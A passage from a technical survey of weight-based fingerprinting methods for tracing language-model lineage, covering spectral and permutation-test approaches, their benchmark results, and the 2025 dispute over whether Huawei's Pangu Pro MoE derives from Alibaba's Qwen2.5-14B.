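This subtraction explains the drop from 0.027 to 0.0015 mentioned earlier for independent GPT-2 models. These models have *d* = 384, and their squared trace averages 9.4 times the squared length of *M*, where the maximum possible is 384 times. The identity component therefore makes up 9.4/384, or about 2.4%, of the squared length. Two models with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.024 if their traces had the same sign, as they mostly do, which is close to the observed 0.027. Removing the component barely affected accuracy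 on this benchmark, since the uncentered version also separated all the pairs. The subtraction would matter more for a descendant whose score had fallen to a few hundredths.

The two main benchmarks use small models trained for the purpose, so their ancestry is certain. The MLP benchmark has 52 pairs. The researchers trained two 16-block root models with *d* = 48 on synthetic regression tasks, then made 15 descendants of each by fine-tuning (on the same task or a new one), adding noise, pruning and quantizing. That gives 30 related pairs. In the other 22, a root is paired with either a model trained from another seed or a distilled student that started from fresh weights. The GPT-2 benchmark has 45 pairs, and its models have about 30 million parameters each and were trained to write children's stories. Of these pairs, 21 are related and 24 are not, including three with distilled students.

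The table gives AUROC before and after the researchers rearranged the descendants' hidden units.

| Score | MLP, original | MLP, reordered | MLP, reordered and rescaled | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered signature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain cosine | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance between singular values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

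Plain cosine does as well as the centered score on models whose weights have not been rearranged. It also kept a perfect AUROC on the reordered GPT-2 models, but only because AUROC depends on how the scores rank. The scores fell by 97%, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed practically all the descendants. In the earlier shuffling experiment on four public models, plain cosine lost over 93% of its signal, while the centered score changed by less than one part in ten million.

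On the GPT-2 benchmark, the lowest score of any descendant was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights pruned, and the highest score of any unrelated model was 0.004. This gap is large but based on few independent models. There were eight GPT-2 roots, so each test root had seven independent ones for comparison, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/8. The threshold also doesn't transfer between architectures. In a larger set of MLP pairs, unrelated models scored as high as 0.20. Among public models, the method also separated Llama 2's descendants from independent models that resemble it, and Code Llama scored 0.336.

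Reordering or rescaling hidden units does not change the score, and by the same algebra, changes inside heads leave the attention products unchanged. Rotating the main channel does change the score. *Training Leaves Traces* excludes this case because learned gains block rotation. But gains do not block reordering the channel's entries or flipping their signs, which are special cases of rotation (or reflection), as the proof in *AWM* shows. Either would rearrange the entries of *R* or change their signs, which could lower the score much as shuffling lowers plain cosine. The benchmarks did not include these changes. The method also requires the two models to have the same depth and the same *d*. Invariance does not protect against further training meant to lower the score. In one experiment with small MLPs, such training lowered the score to the level of an independent model and raised the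 loss by only 1.5%.

### Singular values: GhostSpec and SELF

Singular values avoid the problem with the main channel because rotating a matrix's input or output does not change them. A matrix turns a sphere of input vectors into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Rotation can change the ellipsoid's orientation but not its shape. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs also preserves the shape, and therefore the singular values.

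Unequal rescaling changes the shape, so the distance between singular values fell to an AUROC of 0.00 in the table. By this measure, every rescaled descendant was further from its parent than every unrelated model was. GhostSpec and SELF avoid this problem by taking the singular values of matrix products in which the rescaling cancels.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a method that computes the singular values of *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K and *W*_O*W*_V for every block. To compare two blocks, it keeps only the largest values, with a cutoff based on how many of them matter, and rescales these to run from 0 to 1. The distance between the blocks is the mean squared difference between their rescaled values. If one model has more blocks than the other, an alignment algorithm matches them in order so that the total distance, including a penalty for each skipped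 block, is as low as possible. A formula then converts the average distance into a similarity between 0 and 1.

Copies of Llama 2 7B with reordered or rescaled weights scored 0.976, as high as any related pair listed with that model. Llemma scored 0.953, and Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, a heavily pruned descendant, scored 0.889. On 55 pairs, GhostSpec had an F1 score of 0.987, a measure that combines precision and power. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized F1 on those same pairs, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

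Scores for unrelated models vary much more. Against Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.00 but OPT 6.7B scored 0.50. Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B, which come from different companies and have no documented lineage connecting them, scored 0.78. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches space, but not in which directions. For example, all rotation matrices have singular values of exactly 1, so they would count as identical. Sorted singular values form a smooth, falling curve, and two independently trained models can easily produce curves of similar shape. GhostSpec is insensitive to rearrangement because it discards the directions, but they are also much of what distinguishes one model from another.

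SELF uses only the query-key product, but it computes both the singular values and the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a square matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn. If a rearrangement changes the product *X* into *RXR*ᵀ, both sets of numbers stay the same. SELF keeps the 256 largest of each from the first eight blocks, scales each set to length 1, and adds up the absolute differences between two models. It counts the models as related if the total is below 24. When a model shares each key matrix among several query heads to save memory, SELF repeats the shared matrix so that the sizes match.

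Why should these numbers survive fine-tuning? For singular values there is a simple guarantee, known as Weyl's inequality:

$$|\sigma_i(X+\Delta)-\sigma_i(X)|\le\lVert\Delta\rVert_2,$$

where ‖Δ‖₂ is the largest singular value of the change Δ. A small change to the product can only move each singular value a little. Eigenvalues have a weaker guarantee, because the limit on their movement includes a sensitivity factor that can be large. In one block of Llama 2 7B it averaged 32 and reached 931. The actual shifts in two fine-tunes were well below the limits, and the total distances from Llama 2 7B were 0.8 for its chat version and 12.7 for Code Llama.

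On a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF had 99.6% accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its power was 97.9%, compared with 88.8% for HuRef's invariant terms, although their AUROCs were nearly identical (0.986 and 0.987). SELF and the other methods all missed a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights. The threshold of 24 gave the highest accuracy on this benchmark, but some related models came close to it, with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B at 21.0 and a pruned Llama 2 descendant at 23.3. The unrelated model nearest to either of the two main targets was at 34.5.

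The choice of matrices matters. With the last eight blocks instead of the first eight, or with the value-output product instead of the query-key product, some unrelated models were closer together than some related ones. GhostSpec bases half of its score on the value-output product and uses all the blocks. It normalizes differently, so the result may not carry over, but these choices could partly explain its high scores on some unrelated pairs.

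Zhang and colleagues also tested SELF's invariance experimentally. Reordering the main channel of OPT 1.3B changed the fingerprint by 0.005, and applying invertible maps inside its attention heads changed it by at most 0.026, both far below the threshold of 24. OPT doesn't use rotary position embedding, so its heads permit far more such maps than the heads in Llama or Qwen.

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, go further and reduce each matrix to a single number. They square its singular values, sort the squares as λ₁ ≤ … ≤ λₙ, and measure how quickly the upper half falls off:

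$$\alpha=1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k})},\qquad k=\frac n2.$$

The formula uses only ratios, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change α. Rotating the matrix on either side doesn't change it either. The method doesn't require multiplying matrices together or matching units. But it analyzes each matrix separately, so rescaling individual hidden units by different factors changes α.

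### AWM's matching and kernel alignment

AWM, from the group behind HuRef, is designed to undo changes to the main channel instead of cancelling them. It first takes the embeddings of tokens that appear in both vocabularies and treats each entry of the main channel as a column of numbers, one per token. If one model is a reordered copy of the other, every column in the first has a near-duplicate in the second, possibly with its sign flipped. AWM computes the cosine between every pair of columns, one from each model, and finds the one-to-one matching with the largest sum of absolute cosines. A negative cosine in a matched pair means that the entry's sign needs to be flipped. About 100 shared tokens are enough.

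AWM then applies the matching to the query and key matrices and compares them block by block. The heads may still have been rotated internally, and estimating those rotations would require fitting a very large number of extra parameters. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this. For a matrix *X*, it computes the table *K* = *XX*ᵀ, which holds the inner product of every pair of rows, and compares these tables instead of the matrices. Rotating the columns turns *X* into *XC*, and (*XC*)(*XC*)ᵀ = *XCC*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, so the table stays the same. In AWM, *X* is *W*_Qᵀ or *W*_Kᵀ, and its rows correspond to entries of the main channel.

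The standard version of CKA has a bias that resembles the problem with raw cosines of gains. The diagonal of *K* holds each row's product with itself, which is never negative, so even unrelated tables partly agree. AWM uses an unbiased version, which sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the averages:

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(m-1)(m-2)}-\frac{2}{m-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

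Here *K̃* and *L̃* are the tables *K* and *L* with their diagonals set to zero, and **1** is a vector of ones. The similarity is *H*(*K*, *L*) divided by √(*H*(*K*, *K*) *H*(*L*, *L*)), and AWM averages its absolute value over the query and key matrices of all blocks. With the bias correction, models with heavy continued pretraining scored on average 218 standard deviations from the mean of independent pairs, compared with 11 without it.

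Searching for the best matching could create false similarity, since even two random sets of columns have a best matching. AWM limits this risk by finding the matching on the embeddings and measuring similarity on other matrices. A matching that fits the embeddings by chance would not be expected to fit the query matrices too. The results support this, as AWM separated all 60 related pairs from all 90 independent ones. The weakest detection, of a 1-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3 8B, was at 12 standard deviations, while most related pairs were above 200.

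AWM does not use the MLP weights, so reordering or rescaling the MLPs' hidden units does not affect it, but it also cannot detect a model that inherited only the MLPs. Its matching step reverses reordering and sign flips in the main channel. It could not reverse a general rotation, which would mix the columns it needs to match, so AWM relies on learned gains to rule out such rotations. Inside the heads, rotation and uniform scaling do not change CKA, but other invertible maps can. This is a weakness mainly for models without rotary position embedding, whose query and key matrices can be changed in many other ways without altering the model's output.

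## Layer-by-layer summaries, and the Pangu Pro MoE dispute

Centered signatures only work for two models of the same depth and width. A cruder approach reduces each weight matrix to a single number and records how that number changes from the first layer to the last, which gives a curve with a few dozen points. Every transformer has such curves, so an investigator can compare a small model with a large one. In July 2025 a little-known group used these curves to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from one of Alibaba's.

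### The parameter distribution fingerprint

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, summarize each attention matrix by the standard deviation of its entries, which measures how widely the weights scatter. A model with *L* layers has four curves,

$$S^M=(\sigma^M_1,\dots,\sigma^M_L),\qquad \sigma^M_\ell=\operatorname{std}(M_\ell),\qquad M\in\{Q,K,V,O\},$$

one each for the query, key, value and attention output matrices. Yoon and colleagues normalize each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each type of matrix, they then compute the Pearson correlation between the two models' curves, and the average of the four correlations is the overall score. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to the length of the other's by linear interpolation. The normalization makes the curves easier to compare by eye but has no effect on the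 score when the depths match, since Pearson correlation ignores differences in average and scale anyway.

For example, suppose the query matrices of a four-layer model have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, and those of another model have 0.010, 0.014, 0.016 and 0.020. Subtracting the averages leaves (−0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02) and (−0.005, −0.001, 0.001, 0.005), which have a correlation of 0.96. The correlation is high only because both sets of standard deviations rise with depth, even though the weights of the two models differ greatly in size.

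Such a curve can keep its shape through long further training. If training changes a layer's weights by a vector that is ε times as long as the original weights and at right angles to them, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about √(1 + ε²). If ε is 1 in every layer, the cosine between the old and new weights drops to 0.71, but every point on the curve rises by the same 41% and the correlation stays at 1. The score falls only if training changes some layers much more than others.

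Reordering the entries also leaves the curve unchanged, because a standard deviation doesn't depend on their order, and rotation barely changes the curve. But unequal rescaling can change it. Doubling a layer's query matrix and halving its key matrix (along with any biases) leaves the attention scores unchanged but moves one point on each of two curves. By choosing a different factor for each layer, an evader could reshape both curves without affecting the model's output. Yoon and colleagues' normalization only removes a factor that all layers share, though they describe it as protection against rescaling.

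They checked the method on models with documented parents. The curves of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B, were almost identical to its parent's, and two reasoning models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B also kept their parent's curves. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a mixture of experts that Alibaba upcycled from a 1.8-billion-parameter model, still strongly resembled its parent. Upcycling mainly alters the MLPs, which is one reason the method uses attention matrices. They warn that the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

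### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On July 4 a group called HonestAGI posted Yoon and colleagues' paper on GitHub. The paper alleged that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and continued training it, and that Huawei's technical report was partly fabricated. It lists six names, with "Honest AGI Community" as the only affiliation, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the group as anonymous.

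The main evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves. By matrix type, the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for attention output. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

Some of the supporting arguments were weak. Yoon and colleagues considered the high correlation for the output matrices especially strong evidence because further training usually changes those matrices more than the others. If so, a derived model should match its parent least closely in those matrices, but Pangu matched Qwen most closely there. They also cited Huawei's figure of 13 trillion training tokens as proof that the fingerprint survives very long training. This argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu started from Qwen's weights.

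The paper also reported that the MLP curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were remarkably similar, while those of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B differed substantially. This is relevant because upcycling copies the MLPs, but a single comparison pair can't show how often independent models have similar MLP curves. Pangu's tokenizer also differs from Qwen's. The paper's guess is that Huawei reinitialized the embeddings of tokens that didn't match.

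Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had "key innovations in architecture design and technical features". It also called the model the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai also reported that the developers had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. As in the Solar Open case, shared code has little bearing on lineage, and early checkpoints would have been stronger evidence.

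HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers while the international press was covering the dispute. They also write that people argued for days over a score of 0.927 reported on its own, which convinced nobody until it was shown next to the scores of unrelated model pairs.

In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Zhang (2025) makes a more technical criticism, that existing fingerprints don't provide p-values and may link models merely because they were trained on similar data. Zhang's method, MDIR, aligns the token embeddings of two models and calculates a p-value from how well they fit. A later version of the paper compares 25 models and lists Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin". The text gives no p-value for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, so MDIR has not settled the dispute.

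### How much evidence a curve contains

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each of its curves has 48 points. A correlation of 0.927 would have a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ if these points were independent. But neighboring layers tend to have similar values, so the value for layer 21 adds little information once the value for layer 20 is known. Yoon and colleagues rely on this similarity when they interpolate, because they assume that the curves change smoothly with depth. A 32-layer model's curve interpolated to 48 points still has only 32 measured values.

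A standard correction replaces the number of points *n* with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho_a\rho_b}{1+\rho_a\rho_b}.$$

ρ*ₐ* and ρ*_b* are the correlations between neighboring points within each model's curve, and the formula assumes that these correlations decrease steadily as the points get farther apart. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81, and the 48 points are equivalent to 48 × 0.19/1.81, or about 5 independent points. The values of ρ in the table are illustrative, not measured from Pangu or Qwen.

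| Correlation between neighboring layers | Effective number of points | Typical size of a chance correlation | p-value of a correlation of 0.927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0.15 | 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.8 | 10.5 | 0.32 | 0.00003 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A p-value of 0.01 is still some evidence. Averaging over four types of matrix adds more, but not four times as much, because training adjusts the four matrices of a layer together.

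A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes unrelated curves agree only by chance. Developers often use similar architectures, initial weight sizes and training settings, and these can give independent models curves of the same general shape, as in the four-layer example. The models in the HonestAGI comparison mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, well above the average of zero that the formula assumes. Adjusting the sample size cannot fix this. The score has to be compared with scores from a reference set of independent models, preferably with training recipes as similar to one another as those of the disputed pair.

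HonestAGI's reference set was poorly suited to this. Of the fourteen models named in the paper's experiments, nine were from the Qwen family and three from the Llama family. The other two were OLMoE and Pangu itself. The closest comparison for a Huawei model and an Alibaba model is other pairs of models from different developers, but the pairs without Pangu came from only three model families.

### Models from the same series

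Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested the standard-deviation curves on a broader selection of 57 model pairs, which they sorted into three groups. Independent-origin pairs come from different developers. Same-series pairs are different sizes of one model generation, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Shared-base pairs consist of a pretrained model and a version of it with further post-training. They also repeated every comparison with a little random noise added to the weights, for a total of over 110 comparisons.

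Chen and colleagues also proposed a score based on spectral energy, which for a matrix *W* with singular values *s*₁, *s*₂, … is

$$t(W)=\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}=\lVert W\rVert_F.$$

Computing this for every layer gives a curve, and the score is again a Pearson correlation. Unlike the earlier method, this one averages over seven types of matrix, four from attention and three from the MLP. The table shows the ranges without added noise.

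| Group | Pairs | Standard-deviation curves | Spectral energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-origin | 27 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Same-series | 10 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Shared-base | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

On standard-deviation curves, five of the 27 independent-origin pairs scored above Pangu and Qwen's 0.927. The highest was 0.956, for LLaMA-2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B. The counting estimate of the p-value is therefore (5 + 1)/(27 + 1), or about 0.21, which would make HonestAGI's result weak evidence. The estimate is rough because the 27 pairs involve only eight models, and each of the five high-scoring pairs includes Mistral 7B or DeepSeek LLM 7B.

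The same-series pairs make the accusation look even weaker. LLaMA-2 7B and 13B scored 0.984, although AWM measured almost no similarity between their weights. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.986, but they may not be independent. Their AWM score was 0.67, while no other same-series pair exceeded 0.09, which suggests that Mixtral inherited weights from Mistral 7B or a closely related model.

None of this shows that Huawei trained Pangu from scratch. Pangu's score of 0.927 is far below 0.99, a threshold that would have separated the shared-base pairs from all the others. But the shared-base models had received only post-training, whereas Pangu, if it derives from Qwen, was upcycled and trained on trillions more tokens. A score of 0.927 could come from a heavily retrained descendant or from an independent model with a similar recipe.

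The scores themselves also have an unresolved problem. If the entries of a matrix average about zero, its spectral energy is its standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of entries. The number of entries is normally the same in every layer, so it doesn't affect the correlation, and the two methods should give nearly identical results on attention matrices. Yet DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B scored 0.93 on standard deviations and 0.17 on spectral energy. For the MLP matrices alone to explain the gap, their curves would need an average correlation of about −0.84. This is possible but surprising. The software may compute one of the scores differently from the published formula. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the count of five in 27 is better treated as a warning than as a precise error rate.

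Spectral energy distinguished independent-origin from same-series pairs better than the older curves, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.66, but the groups still overlap. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, an independent-origin pair, scored 0.62, higher than six of the ten same-series pairs. Pairs of one Qwen2.5 and one Qwen3 model averaged 0.48, between the averages for independent-origin pairs (0.31) and same-series pairs (0.65). Chen and colleagues interpret the score as a continuous measure of relatedness.

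This sensitivity is a drawback in a dispute over copying. Models of different sizes in the same series typically start from separate random weights, so most pairs of them are independent despite their shared recipe. In an experiment by Zhang, small models trained on the same data from different seeds developed similar patterns in their attention matrices, but MDIR found no significant match between their weights.

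Noise lowered the spectral-energy score of Gemma 2B and 7B from 0.62 to 0.03 and that of Mistral 7B and Mixtral from 0.87 to 0.43, but it hardly changed the standard-deviation scores. This is puzzling because random noise of equal size adds the same amount to the squared standard deviation of every layer, so it should affect both methods similarly. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the noise, giving its standard deviation as 0.0001 in one place and its variance as 0.0001 in another, which implies a standard deviation of 0.01.

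Because all shared-base pairs scored close to 1, Chen and colleagues added a measure of how much post-training had altered a model. It checks how far the 256 output directions with the largest singular values in each matrix have turned. The score averages the three worst-aligned directions in each of the three worst-aligned layers, then averages over the types of matrix. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of the Alpaca dataset gave 0.976, and using the whole dataset gave 0.889. Qwen3-4B and its Thinking version scored 0.184, and a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.357 against the original, so a low score is not evidence that two models are independent.

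### Gate-matrix spectra

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, build a curve from the gate matrices of the MLPs. They take the largest singular values of each gate matrix, 128 by default, divide them by their sum to get proportions *p*₁, *p*₂, …, and compute

$$f=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

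*f* is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix acts strongly. Two equal singular values give *f* = 2, while a split of 90% and 10% gives 1.38. The method divides the layers into eight consecutive groups and averages *f* within each, so every model has eight averages regardless of its depth. The score is the squared Pearson correlation between the two models' averages.

On an initial set of 29 pairs, every related pair scored at least 0.91 and every unrelated pair scored at most 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped. With 64 singular values per matrix and a threshold of 0.9, the method detected 90% of related pairs but wrongly linked four of the 90 unrelated pairs (4.4%).

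These false positives show that treating the points on a depth curve as independent is misleading. Eight independent points would produce a squared correlation of 0.9 or more by chance in about 0.03% of cases. The observed rate was more than a hundred times higher, and close to the 5.1% expected from four independent points. Smooth curves, similar shapes across models, or both could explain the difference.

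Using more groups makes the fingerprint more distinctive but also more fragile. With sixteen groups instead of eight, the highest score among unrelated models in the initial set fell from 0.23 to 0.18. The lowest score among the pruned, quantized and otherwise modified models fell from 0.91 to 0.03, so the method would have missed at least one of them.

Deliberate evasion also appears possible with little loss of performance. He and colleagues changed the gate matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along a few dominant directions, which lowered its score against Qwen2.5-7B to 0.89, just under the threshold of 0.9. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 3.1%. They list accidental matches in large model registries as a subject for further study. At the false-positive rate they observed, comparing one model with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about 44 false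 matches.

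## Permutation tests with exact p-values

The scores described so far are hard to interpret without a reference set of other models, and suitable models are scarce. Zhu and colleagues instead make a reference set from one of the disputed models. They shuffle its hidden units at random many times and compare each shuffled copy with the other model. If the two models are independent, the original order should match the other model no better than a random order does. If the original matches better than nearly all of its copies, that is strong evidence against independence. Under assumptions that hold for most language models, the resulting p-value is exact, whatever data either model was trained on.

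### Why hidden units are interchangeable

Before training, software draws the starting weights of every hidden unit in a block from the same distribution, so reordering the units gives an equally likely set of starting weights. If π is a reordering of the units and θ⁰ is the starting weights, then π(θ⁰) has the same probability distribution as θ⁰.

Training preserves this symmetry. At each step, the software computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should change to reduce the error. A unit's gradient depends on the unit's own weights and on the rest of the network, which receives only the sum of all the units' contributions. The unit's number appears nowhere in the calculation. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient. Adam, a more common choice, also keeps running averages of past gradients, but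 it applies the same formula to every weight. Suppose someone swapped units 5 and 900 before training and then repeated the run with the same data in the same order. Every step would be the same except for the swap, and so would the final model:

$$\pi(A(\theta^0))=A(\pi(\theta^0)),$$

where *A* is the training procedure, as before. Zhu and colleagues call a procedure with this property equivariant.

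The left-hand side is the finished model with its units shuffled, and the right-hand side is the model that training would have produced from reordered starting weights, which were just as likely as the actual ones. A shuffled copy of a trained model is therefore as likely an outcome of training as the original, and it takes almost no computing power to produce.

The test uses only the harmless reorderings described earlier. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the hidden units of each block separately and also shuffle the entries of the main channel.

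### Ranking the original among its copies

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score φ that measures the similarity of two sets of weights, such as cosine similarity or the negative of the distance.
2. Compute φ(θ₁, θ₂) for the original pair.
3. Draw *T* random reorderings π₁, …, π*_T* and compute φ(π*ₜ*(θ₁), θ₂) for each.
4. Count the copies that score higher than the original, breaking any ties at random, and call the number *b*.

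The p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{T+1}.$$

The p-value comes from the counting rule introduced earlier for reference sets, with shuffled copies in place of other models. With *T* = 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 0.01 when the original's test statistic is more extreme than every copy's, and it cannot go lower however similar the models are.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula includes the original in the count. Much genomics software used *b*/*T* instead, which can be zero. An independent pair has a 1% chance of beating all 99 of its copies. If an investigator compared one model with 1,000 independent ones, about ten of the pairs would do so, and *b*/*T* would give each a p-value of zero. The usual correction for many comparisons multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which leaves zero unchanged, so these false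 matches would all survive it.

The correct formula gives those ten pairs a p-value of 0.01. The correction then removes them, along with any true match. A p-value of 0.00001 requires at least 99,999 shuffles, and for a 7-billion-parameter model, each shuffle means going through billions of weights again.

### Why the p-value is valid

Suppose that θ₁ and θ₂ are independent, and that someone receives θ₁ and its *T* shuffled copies without labels. All *T* + 1 versions are equally likely to be the one that training produced. Comparing them with θ₂ doesn't help identify the original, because θ₂ contains no information about the order of θ₁'s units. The original is therefore equally likely to have any rank. The p-value is equally likely to be 1/(*T* + 1), 2/(*T* + 1), …, or 1, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. Zhu and colleagues note that choosing the threshold therefore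 sets the false-positive rate.

The argument does not depend on the training data, which are part of *A*. Shared data may give two models many similar hidden units, but the random initialization determines each unit's position. Zhu and colleagues tested two OLMo models trained on the same data from separate random initializations and found no unusually small p-values. The choice of score φ doesn't affect the false-positive rate, though a poor choice makes the test less likely to detect related models.

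The theorem also makes no assumption about how θ₂ was made, so a developer who trained θ₁ can test someone else's model without trusting their account of how they made it.

Zhu and colleagues' proof implicitly requires the allowed reorderings to form a group, meaning that applying any two in succession gives another allowed reordering, and that the reverse of each is also allowed. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that without this condition the test can produce far too many false positives, or far too few. The set of all reorderings of a block's units is a group. Keeping only those that move every unit, so that no copy resembles the original too closely, would break the guarantee. That set is not a group, because applying a reordering and then its reverse leaves every unit in place, which the set excludes.

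### Why ranking rescues a misleading distance

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) rejected direct comparison of weights because some derived models were further from Llama 2 7B than unrelated models were. Zhu and colleagues ranked the same kind of distance against the distances from 99 shuffles, and this cleanly separated derived models from unrelated ones.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | Raw distance | p-value of ranked distance |
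|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Independent | 121 | 0.98 |
| Amber | Independent | 145 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Derived | 4.15 | 0.01 |
| Orca 2 7B | Derived | 5.73 | 0.01 |
| Code Llama 7B | Derived | 93.3 | 0.01 |
| Llemma 7B | Derived | 189 | 0.01 |

No threshold on the raw distance classifies all six correctly, since Llemma is the furthest away. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ranking effectively standardizes the distances. The algebra supports this. For weight vectors *a* and *b*,

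$$\lVert\pi(a)-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,\langle\pi(a),b\rangle,$$

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Shuffling doesn't change the length of *a*, so the first two terms are the same for the original and all its copies. Only the last term affects the ranking, and it measures how well the entries line up.

In an invented example, the parent's weight vector has length 100. An unrelated model, also of length 100 and at right angles to the parent, is at a distance of 141. A heavily retrained descendant has length 200 and a cosine of 0.3 with the parent, so its distance is 195. The unrelated model is therefore nearer to the parent than the descendant is, despite not being a relative. Shuffled copies of the parent would be about 224 from the descendant, further than the parent itself, but about 141 from the unrelated model, the same as the parent.

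Ranking would also have exposed the mistake in the Solar Open accusation, even without Phi or INTELLECT-3 for comparison. The high cosine between the two models' gains came from their averages and spreads, which reordering the gains doesn't change. Shuffled copies would therefore also have scored about 0.95, and there would have been no reason to expect the original to rank above them.

This way of getting p-values doesn't work for scores designed to withstand shuffling. Singular values, depth curves and HuRef's invariant terms are the same for every shuffled copy, so the original ties with all of them and the p-value depends only on random tie-breaking. Measures of the models' outputs have the same problem, so Zhu and colleagues could only give raw values for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two models' next-token probabilities differ. The divergence was also unreliable,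 since it was higher between Llama 2 and its descendant Code Llama than between Llama 2 and either of two unrelated models, LLaMA 7B and Amber.

### A faster version without shuffling

Zhu and colleagues designed a score that avoids thousands of recomputations because its distribution under independence is known in advance. For each block, they compute the cosine similarity between every row of *U* in one model and every row of *U* in the other. An assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching of rows, and therefore of hidden units, with the highest total similarity. In related models, each row tends to match the row with the same number, whereas all matchings are equally likely if the models are independent.

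Suppose a block has six hidden units, with these invented cosines:

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 | Suspect 5 | Suspect 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent 1** | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| **Parent 2** | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.07 | −0.15 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| **Parent 3** | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| **Parent 4** | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
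| **Parent 5** | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| **Parent 6** | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.79 |

Four units clearly match their counterparts. Units 3 and 4 have drifted, and swapping their matches gives a higher total (0.46 + 0.52) than matching each to its own counterpart (0.41 + 0.44). The best matching is therefore 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6.

The Spearman correlation measures how close this is to the original order. With *h* units and *dᵢ* the difference between unit *i*'s number and its partner's,

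$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

Two units are off by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and *r* = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. To convert this to a p-value, the method computes

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks up the probability that a *t*-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds it. Here *t* is 5.66, and the p-value is 0.0024.

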